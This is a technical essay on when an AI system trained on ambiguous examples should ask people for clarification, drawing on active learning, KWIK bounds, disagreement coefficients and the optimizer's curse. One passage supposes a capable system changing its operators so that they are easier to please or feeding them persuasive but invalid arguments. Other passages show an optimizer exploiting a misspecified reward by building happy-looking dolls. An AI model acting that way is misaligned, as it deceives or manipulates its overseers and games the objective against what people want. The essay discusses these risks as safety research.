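# When an AI system should ask: uncertain goals, disagreement on new inputs, and the number of questions people must answer

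## Ambiguous training data and the idea of asking a person

Engineers rarely write out in full what they want an AI system to do. They give it examples, such as labelled photographs or ratings of past behaviour, and a learning algorithm finds a rule that fits them. Usually many rules fit, and they give different answers on inputs unlike any of the examples. AI safety researchers have proposed that the system should notice when its examples don't determine the answer, and ask a person. This could require too many questions, because a person can answer a few dozen in an afternoon, while a new situation can differ from the old ones in more ways than anyone can list.

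The usual illustration of ambiguous training data is a fable about tanks. In one telling, the US Army trained a neural network on photographs of woods, some with a tank among the trees and some without. The network sorted the training photographs correctly and did just as well on others that the researchers had held back, but it failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that the photographer had taken the tank pictures on one day and the empty ones on another, and only one day was sunny, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

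The tank story is probably untrue. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern collected versions going back to 1992. They differ on the decade, the army, whether the tanks were Soviet, American or plywood, and whether the network detected clouds, shadows or an accident in developing the film. Gwern's best guess is that the story began at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered suggesting at the talk that a tank-detecting network had merely separated a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have shown that Fredkin was right, and the project Gwern thinks was presented there had worked on a processing step that removes absolute brightness.

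Gwern would rather people told true stories, and there are some. In the laboratory of the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, student workers photographed 54 classes of insects one class at a time, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a more recent case, using radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. A network that saw only a thin frame of ground, with the vehicle blanked out, still identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that saw only the vehicle scored 98.5%. Because the ground alone is often enough to identify the vehicle, a high score on the full image does not show whether a network used the ground or the vehicle. On a newer set of civilian vehicles, moving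 to unfamiliar scenes cut accuracy on full images from 96.8% to 22.8%. Removing the background raised it to 30.8%, so the background was misleading in unfamiliar scenes.

### Hypotheses, plausibility and regret

A *hypothesis* is one possible account of what people want, such as "say yes if the picture contains a tank" or "say yes if the picture is bright". A *consistent hypothesis* is one that fits all the training data. If every training photograph with a tank is bright and every one without a tank is dim, both of these hypotheses are consistent. "Say yes if the picture contains a road" is ruled out by any training photograph that shows a tank but no road. The *region of disagreement* is the set of inputs on which at least two consistent hypotheses give different answers. Here it includes bright pictures of empty woods and dim pictures of tanks.

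The *plausibility* of a hypothesis is the probability that it holds, given the data. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of a hypothesis *h* after data *D* is proportional to P(*h*) × P(*D* | *h*), its probability before the data times the probability of the data if *h* is true. Suppose a system starts with 30% on brightness, which is a very simple rule, 10% on tanks, and the other 60% on rules that the photographs go on to refute. Brightness and tanks both predict every label perfectly, so the odds between them stay at three to one, and their plausibilities end up at 75% and 25%. The system now favours the wrong rule, and a million more photographs from the same two days would leave these plausibilities unchanged. A good *query*, a question put to a person whose answer the system then learns from, would correct this. For example, the system could show a person a dim picture of a tank and ask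 whether it should be labelled "yes", since the two rules predict different answers.

Some further terms apply to systems that act as well as classify. A *reward function* scores outcomes or behaviour, and an agent tries to maximize that score. For example, it might give one point for every human-shaped thing that says it is happy. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as building a talking doll whenever there are spare parts. *Regret* is how much worse the agent does than it would have done knowing the true reward function. If the true function counts only living people, and the parts used for dolls could have made fifty people happy, the regret is fifty. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. A system that considers only hypotheses about brightness violates this assumption, and it cannot learn to identify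 tanks however many answers it receives.

### The proposal to ask only when necessary

*The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, applies the fable about pictures to values. It describes a powerful system that builds a causal model of the world, rates the outcomes it could cause, and takes the action that leads to the best one. People train the ratings with labelled examples, in which real happy human beings are rated high and real cases of pointless suffering are rated low. The simplest rule that fits these examples may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system with that rule might build animatronic figures. A single example of a cheerful puppet with a low rating would have prevented this. Soares thought it entirely plausible that nobody would think to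 include one, because the point is so obvious.

Soares worried that a training set can cover every relevant dimension its makers think of and still miss one that matters. More careful data collection helps only with the dimensions they think of. He therefore wanted the system itself to find new, plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no data, and to ask its operators about them. He listed how to do this as an open problem.

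The next year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed the same problem first among eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and called it *inductive ambiguity identification*. In their version of the fable, the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and all the Soviet tanks in the training images stand in sunshine. They wanted a classifier that can recognize that it has never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask the user for clarification. It should identify such ambiguities automatically and query the user "only when necessary". They also wanted the system to make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

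They saw the beginnings of a method in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels. Roughly, such a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and keeps those that gave the training labels a high enough probability. If more than one remains, some ambiguity is left, so the learner looks for an image on which the remaining hypotheses differ, say an American tank in sunshine. It asks a person for the label and discards every hypothesis that got it wrong. Some stricter learners answer "I don't know" whenever their remaining hypotheses disagree by more than a set margin.

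MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk on the same agenda, illustrates the idea with eight points on a plane, four marked plus and four marked minus. Many boundaries can separate the two groups. When a new point falls on the plus side of some boundaries and the minus side of others, the learner asks a person. The talk also gives the example of training pictures that show only house cats and dogs, from which it may be impossible to infer that wild cats count as cats.

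A Bayesian classifier can reach a similar result in a different way. If it has a variable for how much the light level matters, and the training data don't determine that variable's value, it will be most uncertain about exactly those pictures whose label depends on the light. Taylor and colleagues noted that this depends on having the right variables, which is "quite difficult in practice".

The talk also acknowledged that most guarantees in active learning assume either a very simple set of hypotheses or test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. An enemy who hears about the classifier and repaints its tanks breaks the second assumption. Methods that promise to include the right answer 95% of the time do not help where a single error could be very harmful. Realizability, the assumption that the learner's hypotheses include the truth, looks even less plausible,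 since the real universe is far too large to be one of them. The talk proposed a weaker assumption, called a "grain of truth". Let *P* be the unknown true distribution over labelling rules and *Q* the distribution that the system starts from. The assumption is that *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*, where *k* is some fixed number. The system may then badly misjudge how likely a rule is, but it cannot give a likely rule almost no probability. Early results under this assumption were encouraging for some kinds of learning, but the work was unfinished.

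### Wind, elevation and brains

Soares had already seen that a system could ask too many minor questions before reaching an important one. He imagined a system that receives its labelled examples, then spends the first week asking its programmers about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers have long since lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy human-shaped things need to have brains.

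The system's early questions are reasonable given its data. If the air was calm in every training example, the data leave open whether happiness in a gale is worth anything. People find it obvious that brains matter more than whether someone is standing on a mountain, but the labels don't include that information. Suppose a thousand features never varied in training, and the system asks about them in random order at ten a day. It will take fifty days on average to reach the question about brains. If the programmer gives up after two weeks, the system will probably still have to guess about brains, even though it has learned a good deal about weather.

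Soares mentioned a few possible solutions. One could study how people learn concepts from a few examples, since a child can use the word "horse" without first asking whether the wind matters. There might be a compact criterion for which ambiguities are worth raising. A system with a good enough model of human beings might not need to ask at all, because it may already have the data to work out that they care more about brains than about wind. The difficulty would be designing it to use that information in exactly the right way.

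Asking a person also carries risks. If the system rates actions by what its operators prefer, it may give a high rating to changing the operators so that they are easier to please. A flat ban on influencing them would not work, because any question affects the person who hears it. The question can also make the answer unreliable. Suppose a very capable system searches for persuasive moral arguments and asks an operator whether the one it found is valid. If the argument is invalid but overwhelmingly persuasive, the operator will label it "valid".

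### A sharper boundary or a second idea

Even a system that asks few questions can ask the wrong ones. *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (Yudkowsky, 2015) illustrates this with the tank example. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a learner would probably consider it first. If the learner then tries only to locate the exact boundary, it will show the user random fields of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the learner is testing, sees no tanks and says so each time. The learner concludes that only quite sunny pictures count. Although the user answered every question honestly and correctly, the learner is still classifying pictures by brightness, now with a more precise boundary.

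Yudkowsky wanted the system to notice that the user could have been trying to communicate more than one plausible idea. If the positive examples are a strawberry, an apple and a cherry, all red, and the negative example is a yellow carrot, the user could mean red fruits or red objects. Finding the exact shade at which red turns to orange doesn't help the system decide between them. To look for a second idea, he suggested checking whether the positive examples share anything that the learned concept leaves out. He also suggested blocking the learned concept, training again, and seeing whether the system finds a substantially different one that also works.

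The learner in this story fails because its list of hypotheses contains only brightness thresholds, all of which label a fully bright picture as a yes. It therefore never asks about a bright picture of empty woods, which would have exposed the error. If the list also included "contains a tank", even at low plausibility, that picture would fall in the region of disagreement and become a candidate for a query.

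Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that noticing ambiguity is the hard part. In a comment accompanying Arbital's *inductive ambiguity*, a copy of Yudkowsky's page, he wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar image. He thought the remaining problem was motivating systems to respect people's preferences about when to ask for clarification. This is close to Soares's thought about brains and breezes, and it is probably right about systems that know a great deal about people. But a system designed to ask at the right times still needs a way to identify them.

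Adding hypotheses to the list is the obvious fix for the failure Yudkowsky describes, but it worsens the one Soares describes. A longer list is more likely to include the true hypothesis, but it also lets in the ones about wind and elevation. These all fit the data but disagree with one another on some new inputs, which gives the system more to ask about. Trimming the list keeps the questions few but may remove the true hypothesis. A system that learns what people want therefore has to determine which disagreements among its hypotheses to ask about, and whether people can actually answer that many questions.

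## Why consistent hypotheses disagree on almost every new input

Under the most cautious rule, a system answers only when all consistent hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks. The share of new inputs it asks about is then the probability that an input falls in the region of disagreement, written DIS(*V*) for a set of hypotheses *V*. The rule doesn't depend on how plausible each hypothesis is, so if a billion hypotheses label a picture "tank" and one labels it "no tank", the system still asks.

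### Knowing what one knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this rule into a formal model of learning called KWIK. Its first example is an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network and wants the route with the lowest total cost out of three. Three numbers describe each link, and the link's cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know that. On its first trip it takes the middle route and learns that a link described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1.

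Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations perfectly. They also imply a cost of 14 for the top route and 13 for the middle one, so an agent that adopts them will always take the middle route, even though the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the observations determine. Since (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), a link with that description must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the observations. But no combination of the observed links gives (0, 0, 1), so the cost of that link could be anything, and the learner outputs "I don't know". The agent then tries the top route, finds that the link costs 0, and can work out all three weights.

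In the general version, an opponent picks the true hypothesis from a list that the learner also has, then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know" and receives the correct one. A single answer more than ε from the truth fails the whole run. The learner must keep the chance of failure below δ, and it must stay under a fixed number of "I don't know"s for any sequence of inputs. Requiring this limit to hold for any sequence is unusually strict, but it lets the guarantee hold for an agent whose own actions affect which inputs it sees next.

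If the list is finite and the answers are exact, the learner can compute every remaining hypothesis's answer to each new input. If the answers all match, it gives that answer. If not, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each question deletes at least one hypothesis, so a list of |*H*| hypotheses needs at most |*H*| − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular always starts a fight unless a certain other regular is there to stop it. With 20 regulars there are about a million possible crowds but only 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 379 answers to predict every evening.

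For linear rules with *d* weights and exact answers, at most *d* questions are needed, because each one reveals the score in a direction that earlier answers left open, and there are only *d* independent directions. With noisy answers, the bound that Li and colleagues report grows as *d*³/ε⁴, leaving out logarithms. For 1,000 weights and a margin of 0.1, that is ten trillion. This is an upper limit, and a typical run may need far fewer. Even one yes-or-no question can require many repetitions if people answer it inconsistently. Their bound is 738 repetitions to estimate how often the answer is yes to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

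Adding hypotheses need not greatly increase the number of questions. A system can run several KWIK learners side by side, each with its own family of hypotheses, and ask whenever one of them outputs "I don't know" or two of them disagree. With exact answers, the total number of questions is at most the sum of the learners' separate limits, plus one for each family after the first. Similarly, each extra feature in a linear rule adds at most one question, so a thousand irrelevant facts about the weather add at most a thousand. The number of questions can grow much faster when a rule can depend on combinations of features.

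Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an extreme case in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*. Each input is a string of *n* yes-or-no features, and the concept to learn is true of exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible strings. A learner that always guesses "no" makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the right string. A learner that must never be wrong has to say "I don't know" about every new string that might be the right one. In the worst case it does so 2ⁿ − 1 times, or about a billion times for 30 features. At each of those inputs, only one remaining hypothesis predicts "yes". The learner asks even though, if all the hypotheses started out equally plausible, that one has at first only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

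Less contrived concepts have the same problem. For rules that require several features at once, such as "alive, and human, and happy", Li and colleagues note that a guessing learner makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes with *n* features, while a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows as 2^(*n*/2). With 40 features, the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need about a million questions. Whether the extra questions are worth asking depends on how serious the mistakes are. If the one string in a billion describes a catastrophe, the guessing learner's only mistake is to misclassify that catastrophe.

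A learner can also ask fewer questions by accepting a few mistakes, because it can then ignore small minorities of hypotheses. Suppose it has a million hypotheses and is allowed one mistake. It follows the majority when fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree, and otherwise asks. Each question removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than 1,000, so the learner asks at most 2,000 questions. Sayedi and colleagues lower this to about 1,414 by adjusting the threshold as the list shrinks. Their general bound for *k* mistakes is (*k* + 1)|*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)) questions, which gives 300 for two mistakes and 60 for five. With 20 mistakes allowed, the learner can follow the majority every time and never ask. The method must count every hypothesis at every step, so it is impractical for very long lists.

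### An illustration with 1,000 weights

A linear example shows how large the difference can be between "some hypothesis disagrees" and "a plausible hypothesis disagrees". The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a system scores inputs with *d* = 1,000 weights, and a positive score means that people approve. The true weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the system knows this, so its initial plausibilities are right. A person has given exact scores for *n* inputs. A new input *x* has length 1 and a random direction, so its score has variance 1 before any data.

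The system can split *x* into two parts. One part is a combination of the *n* inputs it already has scores for, so it can compute that part's contribution *m* exactly. The other part is perpendicular to all of them, and the data contain no information about its contribution *u*. The known inputs span *n* of the 1,000 directions, so for nearly every *x* the share of variance left unresolved is close to

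*r* = 1 − *n*/*d*.

Adding a multiple of the perpendicular part of *x* to a weight vector leaves all *n* known scores unchanged but can raise or lower the score of *x* by any amount. Consistent hypotheses therefore disagree about the sign of the score for almost every new input, whether *n* is 100 or 900, and this disagreement disappears only with the thousandth answer.

Two hypotheses drawn at random according to their plausibility give *x* the scores *m* + *u*₁ and *m* + *u*₂. Both scores have variance 1 and they share *m*, so their correlation is *n*/*d*. Two normal variables with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the two hypotheses disagree on *x* with probability 47% at *n* = 100 and 14% at *n* = 900.

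Now let the system ask only when the less likely sign has a plausibility above 5%. Given the data, the score of *x* is normal with mean *m* and variance *r*, so the less likely sign has plausibility Φ(−|*m*|/√*r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This exceeds 5% when |*m*| < 1.645√*r*. Across inputs, *m* is itself normal with variance 1 − *r*. The system therefore asks with probability

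P(|*Z*| < 1.645 √(*r*/(1 − *r*))),

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. At *n* = 900 the right-hand side of the inequality is 1.645/3 = 0.548, and the probability is 42%.

| Known scores | Variance unresolved | Two plausible hypotheses give opposite signs | Questions if any consistent hypothesis differs | Questions if the less likely sign is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 47% of inputs | all inputs | nearly all inputs |
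| 500 | 50% | 33% | all inputs | 90% |
| 900 | 10% | 14% | all inputs | 42% |
| 990 | 1% | 5% | all inputs | 13% |

The threshold helps little at first, because after 100 answers the system doesn't know the sign of most new scores, and almost any sensible rule would have it ask. The threshold also postpones more questions than it prevents. The expected waits between questions add up to roughly 1,600 inputs by the thousandth question, compared with 1,000 under the cautious rule. This happens because the system's initial plausibilities treat all thousand weights as equally important, so no small set of answers resolves most of the uncertainty.

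### Accurate hypotheses that disagree almost everywhere

One would expect disagreement to fade as the remaining hypotheses get closer to the truth. The learning theorist Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of how fast it fades in 2007. Take all the hypotheses that differ from the true one, *h*, on at most a share *r* of inputs, and call this set *B*(*h*, *r*). The *disagreement coefficient* θ is the largest value, over all *r* above zero, of the ratio

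P(DIS(*B*(*h*, *r*))) / *r*.

If θ is 2, all hypotheses that are at least 99% accurate agree with one another on at least 98% of inputs. If θ is 50, they may all agree on only half of inputs, because each is wrong on different inputs. *Activized Learning* (2011) informally describes the coefficient as the rate at which the region of disagreement collapses.

*Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) calculates the coefficient for some simple cases. For a single cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, with inputs spread evenly, it is 2, because a slightly wrong cut-off can lie on either side of the true one. For rules that answer "yes" only inside an interval, the coefficient is 4 if the interval is wide, but 1,000 if the interval covers a thousandth of the scale. When the true interval is that narrow, a rule with an even smaller interval elsewhere is almost as accurate as the true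 rule, and such intervals together cover the whole scale. So a concept that is rarely true can produce disagreement everywhere, even when inputs vary along only one dimension.

For linear rules, the coefficient grows with dimension. In Hanneke's third case, inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and each hypothesis cuts the sphere in half through its centre. The coefficient then lies between (π/4)√*d* and π√*d*, so for 1,000 dimensions it is between 25 and 99. This growth is modest compared with the exponentials above, but its effect is large. A cut that differs from the true one on 1% of inputs is tilted from it by about 0.031 radians. Depending on its direction, such a tilt can change the label of any input within that angle of the true boundary. On a circle, only 2% of inputs are that close. In 1,000 dimensions, 68% are, because a random point on the sphere is typically about 1/√1,000,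 or 0.032, from the boundary. With hypotheses that are 97% accurate, the figure is 99.7%. Each of these hypotheses would do well in a test, but for almost any new input, at least two of them disagree.

The coefficient also helps predict how many questions a learner needs. The standard example is an algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which receives a stream of random inputs and requests a label exactly when its consistent hypotheses disagree. Hanneke regards this as the least one could expect of an active learner, because it never asks for a label it could work out but doesn't look for informative questions. More recently, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies the coefficient to learning reward functions, and *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on it for decision trees.

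### Classifiers that abstain unless all hypotheses agree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studied a classifier that learns from a fixed set of *m* random examples and may then refuse to classify an input, and asked how much it can classify if it must never be wrong. The best strategy is to refuse every input on which the consistent hypotheses disagree, because any of those hypotheses could be the truth and so any answer risks an error. The largest share of inputs that such a classifier can handle is therefore one minus the probability of the region of disagreement, as *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states.

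For linear rules, the classifier can test for disagreement without listing any hypotheses. It adds the new input to the training data, once with the label "yes" and once with "no". If some linear rule fits the data each time, the consistent hypotheses disagree and the classifier refuses.

With a finite list *F* of hypotheses and *m* examples, the refused share shrinks in proportion to (|*F*| + ln(1/δ))/*m*. Ignoring the constant factor, a thousand hypotheses and 100,000 examples mean refusing about 1% of inputs, which El-Yaniv and Wiener thought surprisingly little. But this bound grows with |*F*| itself, while bounds for ordinary learning grow only with its logarithm. If a rule can include or omit each of *d* features, |*F*| is 2ᵈ, so every additional feature doubles the number of examples required. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no infallible classifier can do much better in the worst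 case.

For an infinite set of hypotheses, there may be no guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of inputs for which an infallible linear classifier must abstain every time. This can happen when the inputs are points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one point from all the others, so even after a million "no" answers, the next point could still be a "yes". Learning theorists measure this with the *star number*. It is the size of the largest set of inputs where, for each input, some hypothesis differs from one fixed hypothesis on that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set. The star number is infinite for straight lines. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), it determines how often an infallible learner must abstain when it can assume nothing about the distribution of inputs.

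Easier distributions allow some guarantees. If the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the refused share depends on how many training examples are needed to determine the set of consistent hypotheses. For *m* examples in *d* dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener bound this number by a multiple of (log *m*)ᵈ/δ. The bound is useful in two or three dimensions, but in ten dimensions with a million examples, (log *m*)ᵈ is about 250 billion, far more than the number of examples, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025) recounts a later result by El-Yaniv and Wiener, that the algorithm of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner can need exponentially many labels to learn linear classifiers. The exponential growth is therefore not only a weakness of the proof. This doesn't contradict Hanneke's square root, which holds for cuts through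 the centre of an evenly covered sphere.

### When no hypothesis is exactly right

All of these guarantees assume realizability. Without it, even the best available hypothesis makes some wrong predictions, so one error is no longer enough to reject a hypothesis. A learner that deletes hypotheses at the first error may delete all the good ones, while a learner that allows more errors has to keep bad ones for longer.

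In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) allowed the true rule to differ somewhat from every hypothesis on the list and found that learning can become substantially slower, even in simple problems. Taylor and colleagues write that the number of labels a person must provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, *d*, even if all the hypotheses are linear. With exact answers and a true linear rule, the same learner would need only *d* labels.

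*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) describes a related failure for learners that choose which labels to request. If the true rule is outside the list of hypotheses, choosing is no better in the worst case than labelling random inputs, even when every label is correct. The number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated excess error, so an excess error of 1% requires on the order of 10,000 labels. This can happen with a list of only two hypotheses. Large savings become possible again if the learner may abstain.

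The exponential result for KWIK depends on letting an opponent choose the inputs. For inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that a classifier can match the best hypothesis on its list if it may refuse some inputs. Under a technical condition, the refused share shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, at a rate proportional to the disagreement coefficient. Their target is weaker, since the best hypothesis on the list may itself be wrong, and the strategy is hard to compute. Still, the result suggests that the worst numbers arise when something steers the learner towards unfamiliar inputs. This can happen to deployed agents, because an agent that searches for high-scoring actions partly steers itself towards such inputs.

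### Narrower data and stronger priors

Consistent hypotheses disagree less often on real problems, partly because real data usually vary along fewer directions than their raw size suggests. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, for example, so photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Suppose that in the 1,000-weight example all inputs lie within the same 50 directions. Then 50 answers settle every one of them, and even under the cautious rule the system asks nothing more. But the answers contain no information about the other 950 directions, so the consistent hypotheses disagree again on the first input with a component in one of them. If the air was calm in every example, the system will not ask about wind until it meets a windy input.

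The other is that some consistent hypotheses are much more plausible than others. Suppose the example had ten weights with a standard deviation of 1 and 990 with a standard deviation of 0.01. After a few dozen answers, the system would know the ten large weights, leaving about 1% of the variance unresolved. With the 5% threshold, it would then ask about roughly 13% of new inputs. Reaching that level took 990 answers when all the weights had the same standard deviation. Under the cautious rule, the system would still ask about every input until it had 1,000 answers, because that rule gives barely plausible hypotheses as much weight as highly plausible ones.

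Smoothness is another assumption that rules out many hypotheses. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) considers hypotheses that are consistent with the data and also Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs. If the output is +1 at a labelled example, all such hypotheses are positive within a distance of 1/*L* from it, so the system doesn't need to ask there. In many dimensions, though, random inputs are nearly all far from one another, and the number of examples needed to cover the space with such neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Smoothness therefore helps most when the data lie along few directions.

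It is hard to quantify how much of this applies to neural networks. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* says it is difficult to prove KWIK guarantees for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear ones. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and many settings of those weights fit the data. Yet trained networks frequently do well on new inputs of a familiar kind, so training must heavily favour some of the consistent hypotheses, much as a strong prior would. The same preference can cause errors on unfamiliar inputs, as it did for the radar networks that relied on the ground around a vehicle.

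A strong prior reduces the number of questions by making most hypotheses seem too unlikely to ask about, but it can be wrong about them. Suppose one of the 990 weights that the prior treats as minor is for having a brain, and people care about that a great deal. A weight of 1 on that feature is a hundred standard deviations from what the system expects. If having a brain never varied in the training data, the system will give a cheerful doll nearly the same score as a cheerful person without asking anyone.

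## How optimization leads an agent to inputs where hypotheses disagree

A test set measures how a system does on inputs that someone else collected, usually from the same source as the training data. An agent picks some of its own inputs. It scores many options with its learned reward function and carries out the one with the highest score. That option is often unusual, because ordinary options tend to have ordinary scores. Two reward functions can therefore agree on every test example and still disagree about the option the agent chooses.

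### Variables that the objective leaves out

In a 2014 passage that Soares quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a general reason to expect this. An optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

Optimizing an objective can change variables that the objective doesn't mention, because variables often compete for the same resources. Suppose an agent has a tonne of plastic and an objective that counts happy-looking human-shaped figures. The objective doesn't mention size, but a figure a tenth as tall needs a thousandth of the plastic, so the agent makes the figures as small as its tools allow. Soares describes a similar case with three quantities, which are the number of figures, their average size and their average moral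 worth. Almost all human experience lies in a small region where the figures are about two metres tall and have moral worth, while the highest counts lie far outside it. Examples from the small region can't show whether people care about the count alone.

He compares this to a theorem in linear programming, which says that the maximum of a linear score under linear constraints always occurs at a corner of the permitted region, where variables have reached their limits, or along an edge that includes such corners. Training examples seldom come from corners. Search can also find variables that nobody had listed. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

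### Two features that were always equal

Whether an agent ends up at inputs where its hypotheses disagree depends on what it maximizes. Suppose the reward is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the features *x*₁ and *x*₂ were equal in every training example. People scored each example at twice the shared value, so any weights that sum to 2 fit the data, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). These weights all give the same scores on a test set from the same source.

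Now let the agent choose any point on a disk of radius 10. An agent that trusts the weights (2, 0) picks (10, 0), which is worth 20 under those weights and 0 under the rival weights (0, 2). An agent that finds the two hypotheses equally plausible maximizes their average, which has weights (1, 1). It picks (7.07, 7.07), where the hypotheses agree because both give a value of 14.1.

The averaging agent prefers the middle partly because the disk is round. Suppose instead that neither feature can be negative and their sum can be at most 10. The average score is then 10 everywhere on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so the agent has no reason to prefer the middle. If it finds the weights (2, 0) even slightly more plausible than (0, 2), it chooses the corner (10, 0).

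The earlier example with 1,000 unknown weights shows a similar contrast. After seeing 100 exact scores, the agent can choose any input of length 1. If it draws one hypothesis at random according to plausibility and maximizes the score under that hypothesis, it expects about √1,000 = 31.6. The true score will be about 3.2, because the hypothesis is a guess in 900 of the 1,000 directions. If the agent instead maximizes the average score over all hypotheses, the guesses cancel out, and it chooses a combination of the 100 inputs whose scores it already knows. Both the expected score and the true score are then about 10.

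The guesses cancel only because the unknown weights average exactly zero. Suppose the disk example has a third feature that never varied in training, so the data contain no information about its weight. The agent's prior gives this weight a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent can raise the feature from 0 to 100 without affecting the other two. Even the averaging agent raises it to 100, because the expected gain is 10. But the standard deviation of that gain is 100, so the change has a 46% chance of doing harm, and the loss could far exceed the 14.1 gained from the other features. A robot that crosses lava because its designers never thought about lava makes a similar mistake.

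### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of many uncertain scores also makes an agent too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in decision-making generally in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 too high. This error grows to about 2 with 30 options (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*) and 4.9 with a million.

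The effect is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time, and the true value of the option it picks falls short of the estimate by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the average shortfall is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a simulation error in their original paper, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

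An agent that trusts a single reward function and picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick one that the function overrates. Other hypotheses consistent with the data often don't share the error, so they give that option a lower score. Optimization therefore tends to lead the agent to options on which the hypotheses disagree.

The remedy is to adjust the estimates with a prior. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of any high estimate is error, so the agent should treat an estimate of 2 as an expected value of 1. An agent that does this is not disappointed on average, however many options it compares, because each adjusted value is already the average true value given all the estimates. Picking the highest one adds no new information.

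This argument requires a correct prior. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The agent should then keep a fifth of each estimate, but it keeps half. The best of 1,000 options will have an estimate of about 3.6, so the agent expects 1.8 and gets 0.7. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the same point, that a prior wider than the true distribution removes only part of the bias.

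A rarer flaw can do more damage. Suppose the prior is right about the true values, but for one option in 1,000 the error has a standard deviation of 10, and the agent doesn't know this. A check of 100 random options would probably miss the problem. If the agent searches 1,000 options, one of them badly measured, it picks that one about a third of the time. If it searches 10,000, ten of them badly measured, it picks one of the ten 97% of the time. It then typically expects a value of nearly 8 and gets about 0.15, while the best ordinary option would have given it about 2.7.

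Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a very wide search would be expected to find and amplify any large flaw in the prior or in the estimates of error. *AISC team report* reaches a similar view from toy examples. Maximizing expected reward is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs, but in some situations a slightly different prior leads to a much worse result. Averaging over hypotheses is much safer than trusting one of them, but it does not protect an agent from a mistake in the prior.

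### Measurements on language models

For language models, the learned reward is often a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how far such models agree. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task. On held-out comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

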